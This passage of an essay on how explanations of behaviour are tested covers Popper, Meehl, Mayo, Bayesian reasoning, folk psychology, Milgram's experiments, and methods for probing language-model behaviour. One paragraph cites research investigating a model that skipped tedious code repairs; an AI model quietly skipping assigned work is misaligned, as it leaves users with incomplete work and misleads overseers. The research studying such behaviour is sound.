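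Suppose Frank thinks Sally opened the window for his sake, which implies that she would leave it shut when he was out. The next day he goes out and she opens it anyway. He could say that she expected him back soon. This would be a reasonable way to save his explanation if he then predicted that she would leave the window shut on days when she knew he would be away until evening, and she did leave it shut. If she opened it on those days too, and he then said that she must have been thinking of him, he would only be protecting his explanation.

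Meehl added that a theory deserves to be defended only if it has a record of impressive successes, which he called "money in the bank" (quoted in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*). *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a summary of another of his papers, specifies that these successes should be precise and unexpected predictions that came true. Unlike Frank's explanation of one opened window, Newton's theory had such a record. Edmond Halley used it to calculate when a comet would return, and the comet came back on time.

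In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973), Lakatos admitted that his rule cannot settle matters quickly, because a line of research may need decades before it makes progress. He added that scientists may honestly stick with a degenerating one if they keep the record public. This patience suits large theories that can develop in many directions, but someone explaining a friend's behaviour would usually do better to follow Popper's stricter advice and decide beforehand which observations would count as a refutation.

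### Predicting only a direction

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (Meehl, 1967), Meehl argued that even successful predictions can be weak evidence for a psychological theory. Such a theory usually implies only that one group will score higher than another, or that two things will go together. Researchers collect data and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they found. If the answer is less than 5%, they call the result statistically significant and count it in favour of the theory. Meehl objected that there is nearly always some real difference, whether or not the theory is true.

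Family income, schooling and genes influence almost everything about a person, so almost all human traits are at least slightly correlated with each other. Meehl called this the crud factor. He and the psychologist David Lykken looked at a questionnaire that 57,000 Minnesota high-school seniors had answered in 1966, covering family, religion, school, hobbies and plans. When they compared 15 variables in pairs, all 105 pairs had a statistically significant relationship. When they split the hobbies and school clubs into separate yes-or-no variables, making 45 variables and 990 pairs, 92% of the pairs did.

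Some of the relationships were large. Among Baptists, 83% said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of Lutherans. Students who were only children were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist. The sample was too large for chance to explain these differences. Meehl thought some had several plausible explanations and others were baffling. A researcher who picked a theory and a pair of variables at random would have had an excellent chance of finding a significant relationship.

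That researcher would still have to guess the direction. Meehl imagined someone testing worthless theories by assigning each one a direction at random. With perfect measurements, half the predictions would succeed. He compared this to being impressed by a forecast of rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

Real studies are less sensitive. In his 1990 paper, Meehl assumed that seemingly unrelated variables have an average correlation of 0.30 and that a study has 37 people in each of two groups, which he thought typical. Such a study has about a 64% chance of detecting the difference, so a theory that predicts its direction at random succeeds about 32% of the time. If a true theory would succeed 64% of the time, a success multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.64/0.32, or 2. A researcher who thought a worthless theory had only a 5% chance of success would have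 multiplied the odds by 0.64/0.05, or about 13.

The 32% figure depends heavily on the assumed correlation, and Meehl acknowledged that nobody knew its true average. With a correlation of 0.10, a worthless theory would have about a 9% chance of passing by the same calculation. But larger samples make even small correlations detectable, which raises the chance towards a half. In physics, better data have the opposite effect. A physical theory often predicts a particular number, so more precise measurements make a false theory less likely to pass.

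The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) that he had read the 1967 paper many times without noticing this contrast. He doubts that psychologists can copy physics, because too much goes on in a person's head for such exact theories to fit. A commenter on his post defended predictions of direction where people had good reason to expect the opposite. Lazarsfeld's readers, for instance, learned something when the survey contradicted their expectations about country and city men. A failed prediction of direction can count heavily against an explanation, even though a successful one adds little support.

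Meehl's 1990 argument applies to studies that compare people as they are, without randomly assigning them to groups. Random assignment largely removes the problem of shared causes, although in 1967 Meehl suspected that almost any experimental treatment has some slight effect. He thought the weakness of the usual tests helped explain psychology's slow progress. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (Meehl, 1978), he wrote that theories in areas such as personality and social psychology tend to be neither refuted nor supported, and fade away as people lose interest.

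### Severe tests

These weak tests lack what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severity. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* credits Mayo and Aris Spanos with a definition under which a claim passes a severe test if two conditions hold. The result must agree with the claim, and if the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well. Meehl's worthless theories can easily meet the first condition but fail the second, because a false theory had a good chance of passing. According to *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019), a claim has not passed a severe test if researchers have done little or nothing that would have refuted it.

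By Mayo's definition, Popper was also wrong about his favourite example. Einstein's theory implied that the Sun bends starlight passing close to it by 1.75 seconds of arc, about twice the 0.87 implied by Newton's. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and their results supported Einstein's prediction. Popper admired how risky the prediction was, and wrote that the theory would have been "simply refuted" if the effect had been absent. Mayo disagrees in *Heads I win, tails you lose* (2015). The instruments were crude, and a change of focus in one telescope had badly blurred a set of photographs. The astronomers could easily have missed a real effect, so finding nothing would have been poor evidence against Einstein.

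Meehl complained in 1978 that scientists who welcome a success but excuse a failure are playing "heads I win, tails you lose". Mayo replies that treating the two results differently can be fair. If someone calls Sally's name across a noisy street and she turns round, she probably heard, but if she doesn't turn round, the noise may have drowned out the call.

The same asymmetry arises with doubtful auxiliary assumptions. Suppose an experiment relies on three of them, and the chance that all three are true is the 51% worked out above. Suppose also that the predicted result is certain if the theory and all three assumptions are true, and otherwise has a 5% chance of appearing. The result then appears about 54% of the time if the theory is true and 5% of the time if it is false, so a success is about eleven times as likely if the theory is true. A failure is about half as likely if the theory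 is true (46% against 95%), so it counts against the theory much less strongly than a success counts for it.

Mayo also disagrees with Lakatos about new predictions. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (Mayo, 1996), she argues that a new prediction can be an easy test and that a known result can be a hard one. If a sensor had recorded the window and the temperature all last summer, Frank could test his explanation on the old records, as long as he had not built it to fit them.

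A claim can be false in many ways, so the words "if the claim were false" do not specify a single alternative. For two centuries, Newton's theory passed tests that Einstein's would also have passed, because the instruments of the time could not detect the differences between their predictions. Those tests were severe against the alternative that gravity weakens with distance in some quite different way, but not against Einstein's theory. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* quotes Mayo as saying that a severe test gives reasons for ruling out "specific versions and degrees" of a mistake. So anyone who claims to have tested an explanation severely should be able to name the alternatives that the test would have detected.

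### A colleague's silence

Omar asked a colleague, Nadia, for comments on a draft, and she hasn't replied. He can think of two explanations. H1 is that he offended her by criticising her talk last week, and H2 is that she has too much work. He thinks H1 is three times as likely as H2.

To compare the explanations, he can use the likelihood ratio,

P(E|H1) / P(E|H2),

which is the probability of an observation E if H1 is true, divided by its probability if H2 is true. Multiplying his earlier odds by this ratio gives his new odds. He sends a second email and also asks other colleagues whether Nadia has answered them this week. The probabilities below are his estimates, and each row starts from odds of 3 to 1.

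| Observation | If offended (H1) | If overworked (H2) | Likelihood ratio | New odds, H1 to H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She ignores the second email | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 3 to 1 |
| She has answered nobody | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1/7 | 3 to 7 |
| She has answered other people | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 9 to 1 |

Both explanations predict the second silence equally well, so it doesn't change the odds, even though it may feel like confirmation that Nadia is offended. Asking the others is a better test because the answer could move the odds either way. If Nadia has answered nobody, the chance that she is offended falls from 75% to 30%, assuming that one of the two explanations is right. Both could be wrong. She could be ill, for example, which would also explain why she has answered nobody, and the ratio in the table does not compare H1 or H2 with explanations that Omar hasn't considered.

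Omar might object that Nadia goes quiet with everyone when she is upset. He can then raise the probability that she answers nobody, if offended, from 0.1 to 0.7, which makes the ratio 1. But the probabilities of her answering nobody and answering somebody must add up to 1, so the probability that she answers other people, if offended, falls to 0.3. Replies to other people would then no longer support his explanation either. This makes Popper's complaint about Adler more exact. Someone can use inferiority to explain both drowning a child and saving one, but cannot give both outcomes a high probability.

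Likelihood ratios also work for explanations that no observation strictly contradicts. Suppose Omar believes that Nadia ignores 80% of emails from people who have offended her and 20% of emails from everyone else, deciding separately each time. He sends ten more emails and she answers them all. The chance of this is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, if she is offended, and 0.8¹⁰, about 11%, if she isn't. The replies are about a million times as likely if she isn't offended, yet they don't contradict the claim that she is. As Lakatos noted, no finite sample can disprove a theory about probabilities. To deal with this, Popper proposed that researchers adopt a rule in advance for treating sufficiently improbable results as refutations.

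### Where Popperians and Bayesians differ

Bayesians, like Omar, give each explanation a probability and update it as evidence comes in. Popperians judge an explanation by the tests it has survived and refuse to call it probable. Popper argued that every theory has a probability of zero, whatever the evidence. This is easier to accept for a law that covers infinitely many cases than for a claim about why Nadia didn't reply.

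Mayo, who shares much of Popper's outlook, also distinguishes a well-tested claim from a highly probable one. "Nadia has some reason for not replying" is almost certainly true, but nobody has tested it and Omar learns nothing from it. A Bayesian can agree that the claim is useless and still say that probability is the right measure of how much to believe it.

They disagree more sharply about how a researcher decides when to stop collecting data. Suppose a researcher wants to show that Sally opens the window more often when Frank is in. They run a significance test every evening and stop on the first day the result is significant. Even if Frank's presence makes no difference, they will almost certainly get a significant result if they continue for long enough. Mayo (2025) argues that a method bound to find an effect has not tested for one, and objects that the likelihood ratio takes no account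 of this. The ratio depends only on how probable the data are under the two hypotheses, so it is the same whether the researcher had always planned to stop on that day or stopped because the result looked good.

Bayesians reply that the same window openings provide the same evidence, whatever the researcher intended. They also have some protection against being misled. If both hypotheses give exact probabilities and one of them is true, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever reaches 20 to 1 in favour of the false one is at most 1 in 20, however long the researcher keeps collecting data. This protection disappears if the researcher can choose the hypotheses after seeing the data.

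Researchers often try to prevent such choices by publishing their plans before they start. Rubin (2025) argues that if researchers may depart from the plan when the data seem to call for it, publishing the plan does not make it easier to judge how severe the test was, in Mayo's sense. Nobody knows how many such departures the researchers would make if they repeated the study many times, or can therefore say how often the procedure would mislead them.

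Some statisticians use ideas from both sides. Gelman builds Bayesian models but expects each to be wrong somewhere, and he keeps gathering data until the model fails and he can replace it with a better one.

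## Whether common-sense psychology can be refuted at all

When Frank says that Sally opened the window because she wanted cooler air, he takes for granted that people try to get what they want if they believe they can. Philosophers call such assumptions about beliefs, wishes and feelings common-sense psychology, or folk psychology. Frank could easily be wrong about Sally, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would refute the general assumption. If Sally had said she wanted cooler air and then stayed in her chair, most people would conclude that she didn't want it very much or was too tired to get up, not that wanting things has nothing to do with trying to get them.

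Popper complained that Adler's followers could explain any behaviour. If common-sense psychology can also explain any behaviour, nearly every explanation that people give of one another might have the same defect.

### Following from the meanings of words

The Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund argued that the assumptions of common-sense psychology can't be refuted because they are true by definition. His best-known target was the theory in Albert Bandura's *Self-efficacy* (1977), which concerns a person's belief that they can do a particular thing. Bandura wrote in *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency* (1982) that people avoid activities they believe are beyond them and confidently take on those they think they can manage.

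In 1978 Smedslund translated the theory into ordinary language and argued that its claims were logically necessary. Suppose that Priya is afraid of snakes and a therapist asks her to hold one. A proof in Smedslund's style would run:

1. Wanting to do something includes being ready to try it when you believe you can and nothing else gets in the way.
2. Priya wants to hold the snake.
3. She believes she can.
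4. Nothing else gets in the way, such as a stronger wish or a distraction.
5. So she will try to hold the snake.

To check whether a statement needs testing, Smedslund asked whether anyone could sensibly deny it. If someone said that Priya wanted to hold the snake, was sure she could, had nothing in her way, and didn't try, a listener would probably ask what the speaker meant by "wanted". Smedslund called research pseudo-empirical if it tests claims that people can know to be true without any test. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Motivation as self-efficacy* illustrates his complaint. It says that students are more willing to choose tasks they feel confident about, calls this "almost inevitable, given the definition" of self-efficacy, and adds that research supports it.

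*Respect for Thought* (Lindstad, Stänicke and Valsiner, 2020), a collection of essays on Smedslund's work, includes his own account of the dispute with Bandura. Bandura replied that the theory was empirical because researchers could test it, and that a logical proof does not guarantee that observations will agree. Smedslund could not understand this at first, but he later made sense of it. By definition, a surprised person has experienced something unexpected. But someone might tell a researcher that she is surprised and that nothing unexpected has happened. She could be lying, or she could have misheard the question or still be learning the language.

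In Meehl's example, a failed prediction showed that the theory T or at least one of the assumptions A₁, A₂ and C was false. If T is true by definition, only the assumptions can be false. Smedslund therefore accepts that predictions from Bandura's theory can fail, but thinks that researchers can learn only about their methods and the circumstances from these failures.

People who have just rated their own ability might feel obliged to live up to the rating, which would make self-efficacy look like a better predictor than it is. *Social Demand* (Telch, Bandura and colleagues, 1982) describes earlier studies that tested this. In those studies, people performed no differently if they had rated themselves first, or if they gave their ratings in public rather than in private.

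Smedslund's argument also covers less of the theory than he thought. Bandura claimed in 1977 that treatments in which people do the thing they fear change them more than treatments that rely on talk or imagination. Someone could deny this without contradiction, since a patient might trust a therapist's assurance more than a single lucky success. Bandura also held that confident people try harder, but a confident student might decide there is no need to revise. Vancouver's *Response to Bandura* gives one side of a long dispute about whether confidence can harm performance. Confidence could sensibly have either effect, so we can't tell from the meanings of the words which is more common.

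The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, in *It Ain't Necessarily So*, objected that psychology often surprises us, which is hard to explain if it only spells out what everyone knows. The objection isn't conclusive, because mathematical theorems can be surprising even though they follow from axioms. But Milkman's judges could not have deduced from definitions which of the 54 gym programmes would work best. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (1999), in *Smedslund the illusionist*, accused Smedslund of making psychology look like a deductive science. Hindsight could help create that appearance, since anyone who knows a result can look for definitions that seem to imply it.

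Smedslund later built a system of definitions and axioms for all of common-sense psychology. When he restructured it in 1997, he kept 96 of the 109 basic propositions from the 1988 version, and he took this as a sign that common sense has a stable core. But he wrote both versions, so the overlap may only show that his own views were stable.

Better evidence for his view comes from questionnaires. In *Predicting Survey Responses* (2014), Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues used computer programs to measure how similar survey questions were in meaning, and used this to predict how people's answers would correlate. The method accounted for most of the pattern in answers to standard surveys about leadership and motivation at work, but did much worse on a personality test. So if workers who call their manager inspiring also say they feel motivated, part of that correlation may come from the wording.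 However, similarity in meaning is looser than the logical necessity Smedslund had in mind, and survey answers are not the same as behaviour.

Smedslund still held his position in 2019, when *Språkanalyse må erstatte empirisk forskning* ("Language analysis must replace empirical research") complained that psychologists overvalue data and undervalue the self-evident. His second argument is that every experience changes a person permanently, so researchers can never exactly recreate the conditions of an earlier study, and they find temporary regularities instead of laws. The science blogger Neuroskeptic, who summarises this argument in *Can Psychology Be an Empirical Science?*, replies that history isn't physics either but still contains facts. The second argument is also hard to reconcile with the first, because nobody could discover a temporary regularity by thinking about the meanings of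 words.

Smedslund compared psychologists to the geometers before Euclid, who had yet to make explicit what everyone implicitly knew about space. The comparison exposes a gap in his case. Euclid's theorems follow from his axioms, but according to Einstein's theory of gravity, space near the Sun does not quite fit them. The proofs are valid, but they never showed that real space satisfies his axioms. Similarly, a proof based on definitions of "wanting" and "believing" can't show that people have states that fit those definitions.

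### Assuming that people make sense

Davidson also thought that the link between wanting, believing and acting was more than an ordinary hypothesis, but he based this on how we attribute beliefs and desires to people. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, he pointed out that we can't work out someone's beliefs one at a time from what they do. A man who takes an umbrella probably expects rain and wants to stay dry, but he could instead expect sunshine and want shade. The beliefs we attribute to him depend on the desires we attribute to him, and vice versa.

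To work out which beliefs and desires explain a person's behaviour, we have to assume that their beliefs are mostly true and consistent and that they usually act on them sensibly. Without that assumption, any behaviour would fit any set of beliefs and desires. Davidson concluded that we could never discover that someone's beliefs and desires were completely irrational, because we would then have no reason to think that they had any.

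He compared this to measuring length. If rod A is longer than B, and B is longer than C, then A must be longer than C. Someone whose measurements broke this principle would suspect the ruler or the rods, because assigning lengths would make no sense without the principle.

A simple model shows why a single failure can't refute the scheme. Suppose Sally gets up to open the window if

p × u > c,

where p is how probable she thinks it is that the air outside is cooler, u is how much she would value cooler air, and c is how much she minds getting up. On Monday she thinks there is a 90% chance that it is cooler outside, and she stays in her chair. This fits the model if c is at least 0.9u. On Tuesday she thinks there is only a 30% chance, and she opens the window. This fits if c is less than 0.3u. Each day makes sense by itself, but if u is positive and neither u nor c has changed, the two days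 contradict each other.

A defender of the scheme can always say that Sally minded the heat more on Tuesday. So the scheme makes testable predictions only if we also assume how stable people's wants are, or measure those wants separately.

Experiments on reasoning further challenge Davidson's argument. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this a fallacy. Smedslund instead called it a misunderstanding. He argued that we need to know what people mean before we can judge their logic, and that we need to assume they are logical before we can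 tell what they mean.

One of Smedslund's own experiments makes this hard to accept. In 1963 he gave nursing students cards, each showing whether a patient had a certain symptom and a certain disease. The symptom was equally common in patients with and without the disease, but nearly all the students thought the two were connected. They had looked mainly at the patients who had both. In a chapter of *Respect for Thought*, Teigen notes the irony that Smedslund, who later treated rationality as a basic assumption, had been among the first to demonstrate this failing.

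Davidson could reply that we recognise the nurses' mistake only because we assume that they knew what a patient was, could read the cards and wanted to answer correctly. That seems right, but it leaves open how rational people have to be. Unless someone specifies how much irrationality would be too much, any experimental result is compatible with the claim that people are "largely rational". We might also understand other people by assuming that they are like us, including in their mistakes. The nurses' error would then be no harder to understand than a correct answer.

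### A theory that might be false

The philosopher Paul Churchland thought that common-sense psychology could be refuted, and probably would be. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he treated it as a theory that people use to explain behaviour, much as physicists use theories to explain motion. In his view, the theory postulates beliefs and desires, which may turn out not to exist. This position is called eliminativism.

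Churchland judged common-sense psychology by its record as a theory. He argued that it explains little about sleep, learning, memory or mental illness, and that it has barely changed since the ancient Greeks. People also apply it to fewer things than they used to. They once explained storms by saying that the sea was angry, but gave up such explanations when they found better ones. In Lakatos's terms, he called common-sense psychology a stagnant or degenerating research programme, and he expected neuroscience to replace it eventually.

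Churchland's critics replied that eliminativism refutes itself, because anyone who asserts it must believe it. This reply assumes the theory in dispute. Churchland compared it to telling someone who denies the existence of a "vital spirit" that they must have one, or they would be dead.

A better objection is that common-sense psychology works. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out how much it lets us predict from a few words. If a friend says on the phone that she will arrive on the three o'clock flight next Tuesday, we can predict where she will be, to within a few hundred metres, several days ahead. No neuroscientist could do this from a scan of her brain. Also, a theory of why people act hasn't obviously failed if it doesn't explain sleep.

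Some philosophers think we predict other people by imagining ourselves in their position, not by using a theory. This fits Fischhoff's finding that people guess at others' judgements by working out their own. But a method can be unreliable even if it isn't a theory, so this only changes what Churchland would have to show. His most useful point still holds. Even if "people try to get what they want" follows from the meaning of "want", science could discover that nothing in our heads fits that meaning.

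### A stance that has to predict

Daniel Dennett's explanation of why talk of beliefs and desires works does not assume that scientists will find them in the brain. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes different ways of predicting what something will do. We could in principle predict a chess computer's moves from the laws of physics or from the design of its program. In practice we do better to assume that it wants to win, work out what it knows about the position, and expect it to make a good move. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, and thinks that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

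Dennett holds that the intentional stance is justified only when it gives us predictions that we couldn't get as easily without it. This condition excludes objects such as lecterns. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move, but we already knew that it wouldn't.

Dennett also denies that the intentional stance is merely a convenient fiction. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone, including how her fingers will move as she phones in an order for shares. If they don't also see that an email or a shout across the room would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern in her behaviour.

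Critics object that successful prediction reveals too little about what is going on inside. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that held a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. It would be as predictable as a person, but few people would say that it understood anything. Relying on prediction also conflicts with Davidson's view that reasons are causes. Someone who always gives to charity when friends are watching may be equally predictable whether they want to help the poor or to impress their friends. Dennett can answer that the two motives would lead to different behaviour when nobody is watching, but then the evidence has to include those occasions.

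### One explanation at a time

These disputes concern the general scheme that people do what they believe will get them what they want. A particular explanation is much easier to refute because, unlike the scheme, it specifies what someone wants or believes.

Suppose Mara leaves a party early, and a friend says she left because she was jealous. This implies that Mara had seen her partner flirting, or thought she had, and that she would otherwise have stayed. If it turns out that two days earlier she had booked a taxi for the time she left, the explanation is doubtful. If her partner was also at home with a cold, it is almost certainly wrong. Common-sense psychology itself is unaffected, because Mara presumably had some other reason for leaving, such as an early train.

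The distinction is harder to apply when someone seems to act against both their beliefs and their wishes, so that the scheme itself appears to have failed. For example, Ravi washes his hands dozens of times a day, even though he says that they are clean and that he wants to stop, and he sounds sincere.

A defender of common-sense psychology could suggest that Ravi washes his hands to relieve a feeling of dread. If so, he should wash less when the dread fades by itself. If he washes just as often when calm, the defender could suggest that he secretly doubts his hands are clean, but then he should hesitate to prepare food for his children. If he doesn't hesitate, the defender could finally say that Ravi must simply want to wash his hands. Nothing could refute this, but only because the supposed want predicts nothing except the washing it was invented to explain.

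At this point, using the scheme is like applying the intentional stance to a lectern. Habit or a faulty brain circuit might explain Ravi's washing better, if that explanation predicted when he would wash and what would make him stop. People already accept explanations of this kind in extreme cases. After certain brain injuries, a patient's hand may grab things while the patient protests, and nobody insists that the patient wanted them. Repeated failures of particular explanations can therefore give us good reason to stop using the scheme for one kind of behaviour, but they don't show that it is false of Mara.

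AI researchers have to decide whether to apply common-sense psychology to language models, and some have explicitly adopted a version of Dennett's position. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate why a model did something harmful, warns that models may not have coherent, human-like motives. A model might hold a belief at one point in a text but not at another, or one part of the network might drive an action that another part represents as bad. The essay therefore takes an "intentional-stance-like view" and defines motivations as simple factors that help to explain a model's behaviour across many contexts.

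This definition rules out the last explanation of Ravi's washing, because a motive has to explain more than the act that suggested it. For example, the researchers suspected that one model was skipping tedious repairs to a program out of laziness, so they checked whether it skipped them less often when there were fewer to do. It did, but they could have found otherwise, whether or not a language model really wants anything. If no simple factor explained a model's behaviour across contexts, the model would have no motive under this definition.

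## Testing an explanation by changing the situation

The most direct way to test an explanation of behaviour is to predict what should happen without the supposed cause, remove that cause, and compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without it. Researchers used this approach when they gave a model fewer repairs to do to see whether it would still skip them.

The comparison is most informative when rival explanations imply different results, so sending Frank out tests Sally's motive better than turning off the radiator does.

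### Milgram's variations

Stanley Milgram ran psychology's best-known series of experiments of this kind, mostly at Yale University, between August 1961 and May 1962. Participants believed they were in a study of memory and learning. Each acted as a teacher, and an experimenter told them to shock a learner in the next room for every mistake, raising the voltage each time up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but the teacher could hear him scream.

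In this version, 25 of the 40 teachers went all the way to 450 volts. Milgram also had psychiatrists read a description of the procedure and estimate how many would. According to Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, the true figure was 500 times higher than the psychiatrists' estimate, so they must have predicted about one person in 800. Without that forecast, we could easily say now that everyone knows how readily people obey.

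Such a low estimate would make sense if only sadists were willing to go to 450 volts. The result is hard to reconcile with that explanation, since the people Milgram (1963) recruited were typically postal clerks, high school teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. But someone determined to keep the explanation could reply that sadism is far more common than psychiatrists think.

The variations rule out that reply. In one, the experimenter let the teachers choose the voltage. If 25 in every 40 ordinary people were sadists, about 25 of these 40 teachers should have gone to 450 volts, but only one did. In another, the experimenter told the teacher to stop while the learner urged him to carry on, and none of the 20 teachers went to 450 volts.

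The table gives the results of ten versions, from the records that Haslam and colleagues compiled.

| What Milgram changed | Teachers who went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the version described above) | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| The learner did not cry out | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| The teacher held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
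| The experimenter left, telling the teacher to continue | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters gave opposite instructions | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| The learner was the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two other teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| The teacher chose the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| Someone else gave the shocks while the teacher read out the words | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |

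Each version used different people, so these comparisons assume that the groups were alike. Chance could not plausibly produce a gap as large as the one between 25 and 1 out of 40, but smaller gaps are less trustworthy. Milgram ran one procedure twice at Yale with different actors, and 65% of teachers went to 450 volts the first time and 50% the second. He then used the same procedure in a dingy office in the industrial town of Bridgeport, where 47.5% did. The two Yale runs differed by 15 points, so the 15-point gap between Bridgeport and the 62.5% in another version at Yale is poor evidence that the university's prestige made people more obedient. Textbooks often mention the Bridgeport version and usually draw that conclusion from it.

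Haslam and colleagues therefore pooled 21 of the versions, with 740 participants, and described each version by 14 features, such as how close the teacher was to the learner. They then estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Eight features made a difference, but the prestige of the setting did not.

They also questioned the textbook lesson that people won't obey someone without proper authority. The lesson comes from a version in which an actor posing as a fellow participant suggested the voltages, and only 4 of 20 teachers went to 450 volts. But the experimenter had left the voltage up to the participants, so nobody was giving orders. When the experimenter put the supposed fellow participant in charge, 11 of 20 teachers went to the end. The lack of orders therefore explains the low figure better than the lack of authority does.

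### What the variations leave open

Milgram's variations show fairly well what raised and lowered the rate of obedience, but not why. Some psychologists think it depended on whether the teachers identified more with the experimenter or with the learner. Others say the teachers stopped paying attention to one of the two. Haslam and colleagues found that features on the experimenter's side and on the learner's side predicted the results about equally well, so an explanation that covers only one side is incomplete, though many possible explanations remain.

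The teachers may also have doubted that the shocks were real. Milgram's notes suggest that some versions of the experiment were hard to take seriously, and tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the published script when pressing people to continue. The versions may therefore have differed in ways that aren't listed in any table.

Obedience fell to 30% when teachers had to hold the learner's hand on the plate. Perhaps they felt more sympathy, identified more with the learner, or found it harder to believe that he was acting. Any of these would lower obedience, so the fall doesn't show which explanation is right. Testing the explanation about doubt would require changing only what the teachers believed about the shocks, which Milgram did not do.

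Gina Perry, who worked on *Meta-Milgram*, had earlier spent long hours in the Yale archives. Social Science Space's *Research Ethics* (2014) describes how she came to doubt that Milgram had proved anything. That seems too strong, because the explanation about sadists did fail. It failed because it made a definite prediction about what people would do when free to choose, while later explanations have mostly been fitted to already known results.

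### Predicting behaviour in changed situations

Milgram needed 780 people for 23 versions of his experiment. Researchers can give a language model as many versions of a prompt as they want to write, so they can test explanations of its behaviour far more extensively. They can also score an explanation by how well it helps someone predict the results.

This score is called counterfactual simulatability, meaning how much an explanation helps an observer predict behaviour in changed situations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured it with yes-or-no questions. An observer sees a question and a model's answer, then predicts how the model will answer an altered question, such as "Do some birds fly?" instead of "Do all birds fly?" The observer makes these predictions without the explanation and then with it, and the score is

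accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

The subtraction is needed because an observer can often guess the answer without the explanation. Most people would expect a model to say that some birds fly, whatever explanation it gave for its answer about all birds.

Hong and Roth tested explanations that models had written for their own answers, using two other language models as observers. The explanations raised the weaker observer's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The stronger observer had less to gain because it already predicted well without help. When the researchers altered a question by adding background facts, the stronger observer was right 63% of the time with no explanation, which left little room for improvement. An explanation's score therefore depends on the observer and the altered questions as well as on the explanation itself.

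The choice of changes also matters because a high score is evidence that an explanation has found a cause only if some of the changes separate that cause from whatever usually goes with it. A falling barometer, for example, usually predicts a storm, but not on a day when someone has pushed the needle down by hand.

### Thousands of small experiments

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published a method for running thousands of such tests, with AI models doing nearly all the work. The method, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps.

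1. **Sample.** The model under study responds to thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, and this question stays the same from then on.
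3. **Investigate.** The investigator thinks of possible causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the model under study responds another 30 times, and a separate grading model answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
4. **Verify.** An independent judge, also a language model, reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the investigator's explanation.

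Fixing the question early serves the same purpose as Popper's advice to decide beforehand what would count as a refutation. An investigator who can redefine the behaviour after each edit can make almost any explanation fit.

One of these investigations found that Gemma often gave the wrong range for the output of a short piece of code. The code picks a random fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by an input called "max", rounds down, and adds an input called "min". With 10 as "max" and 2 as "min", the result can be any whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually said 2 to 9. The names make this mistake easy, because one would expect "max" to set an upper limit on the result. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, and in 1 of 30 when the inputs were renamed "a" and "b".

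The renaming did not show why the original names mattered, so the investigator tried other names. "Upper" and "lower" also produced the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. These results support the broader explanation that Gemma makes the mistake when the names suggest a range.

Some of the causes would have been hard to guess from the behaviour. One model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline, which the investigator traced to the words "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt. The story stayed a comedy when "I love being accepted" replaced those words.

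### Why the outcomes count and the explanations do not

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. They excluded edits with effects in between.

The gap between the thresholds makes it less likely that a chance difference will be mistaken for an effect. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it, two batches of 30 responses will still differ by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time, but fewer than one in a thousand pairs will differ by 50 points or more. But the gap also excludes moderate effects. It excludes many uncommon behaviours too, since an edit can't lower a rate of 30% by 50 points.

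Each false claim concerns an edit that the investigator thought worth testing, so an observer can't reject it on plausibility alone.

The measured outcomes serve as the ground truth because anyone with access to the model can check them by repeating the edit. Nobody knows the real cause of the behaviour, so a written explanation can't be checked against it. A poor investigator will think of dull edits, but their results will be just as valid.

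A result could depend on the exact wording of an edit. To check for this, Karvonen and colleagues gave another AI agent only a description of each edit and had it make the change itself. About 90% of the claims passed, and the researchers removed the rest from their main dataset.

### Three tools that did not help

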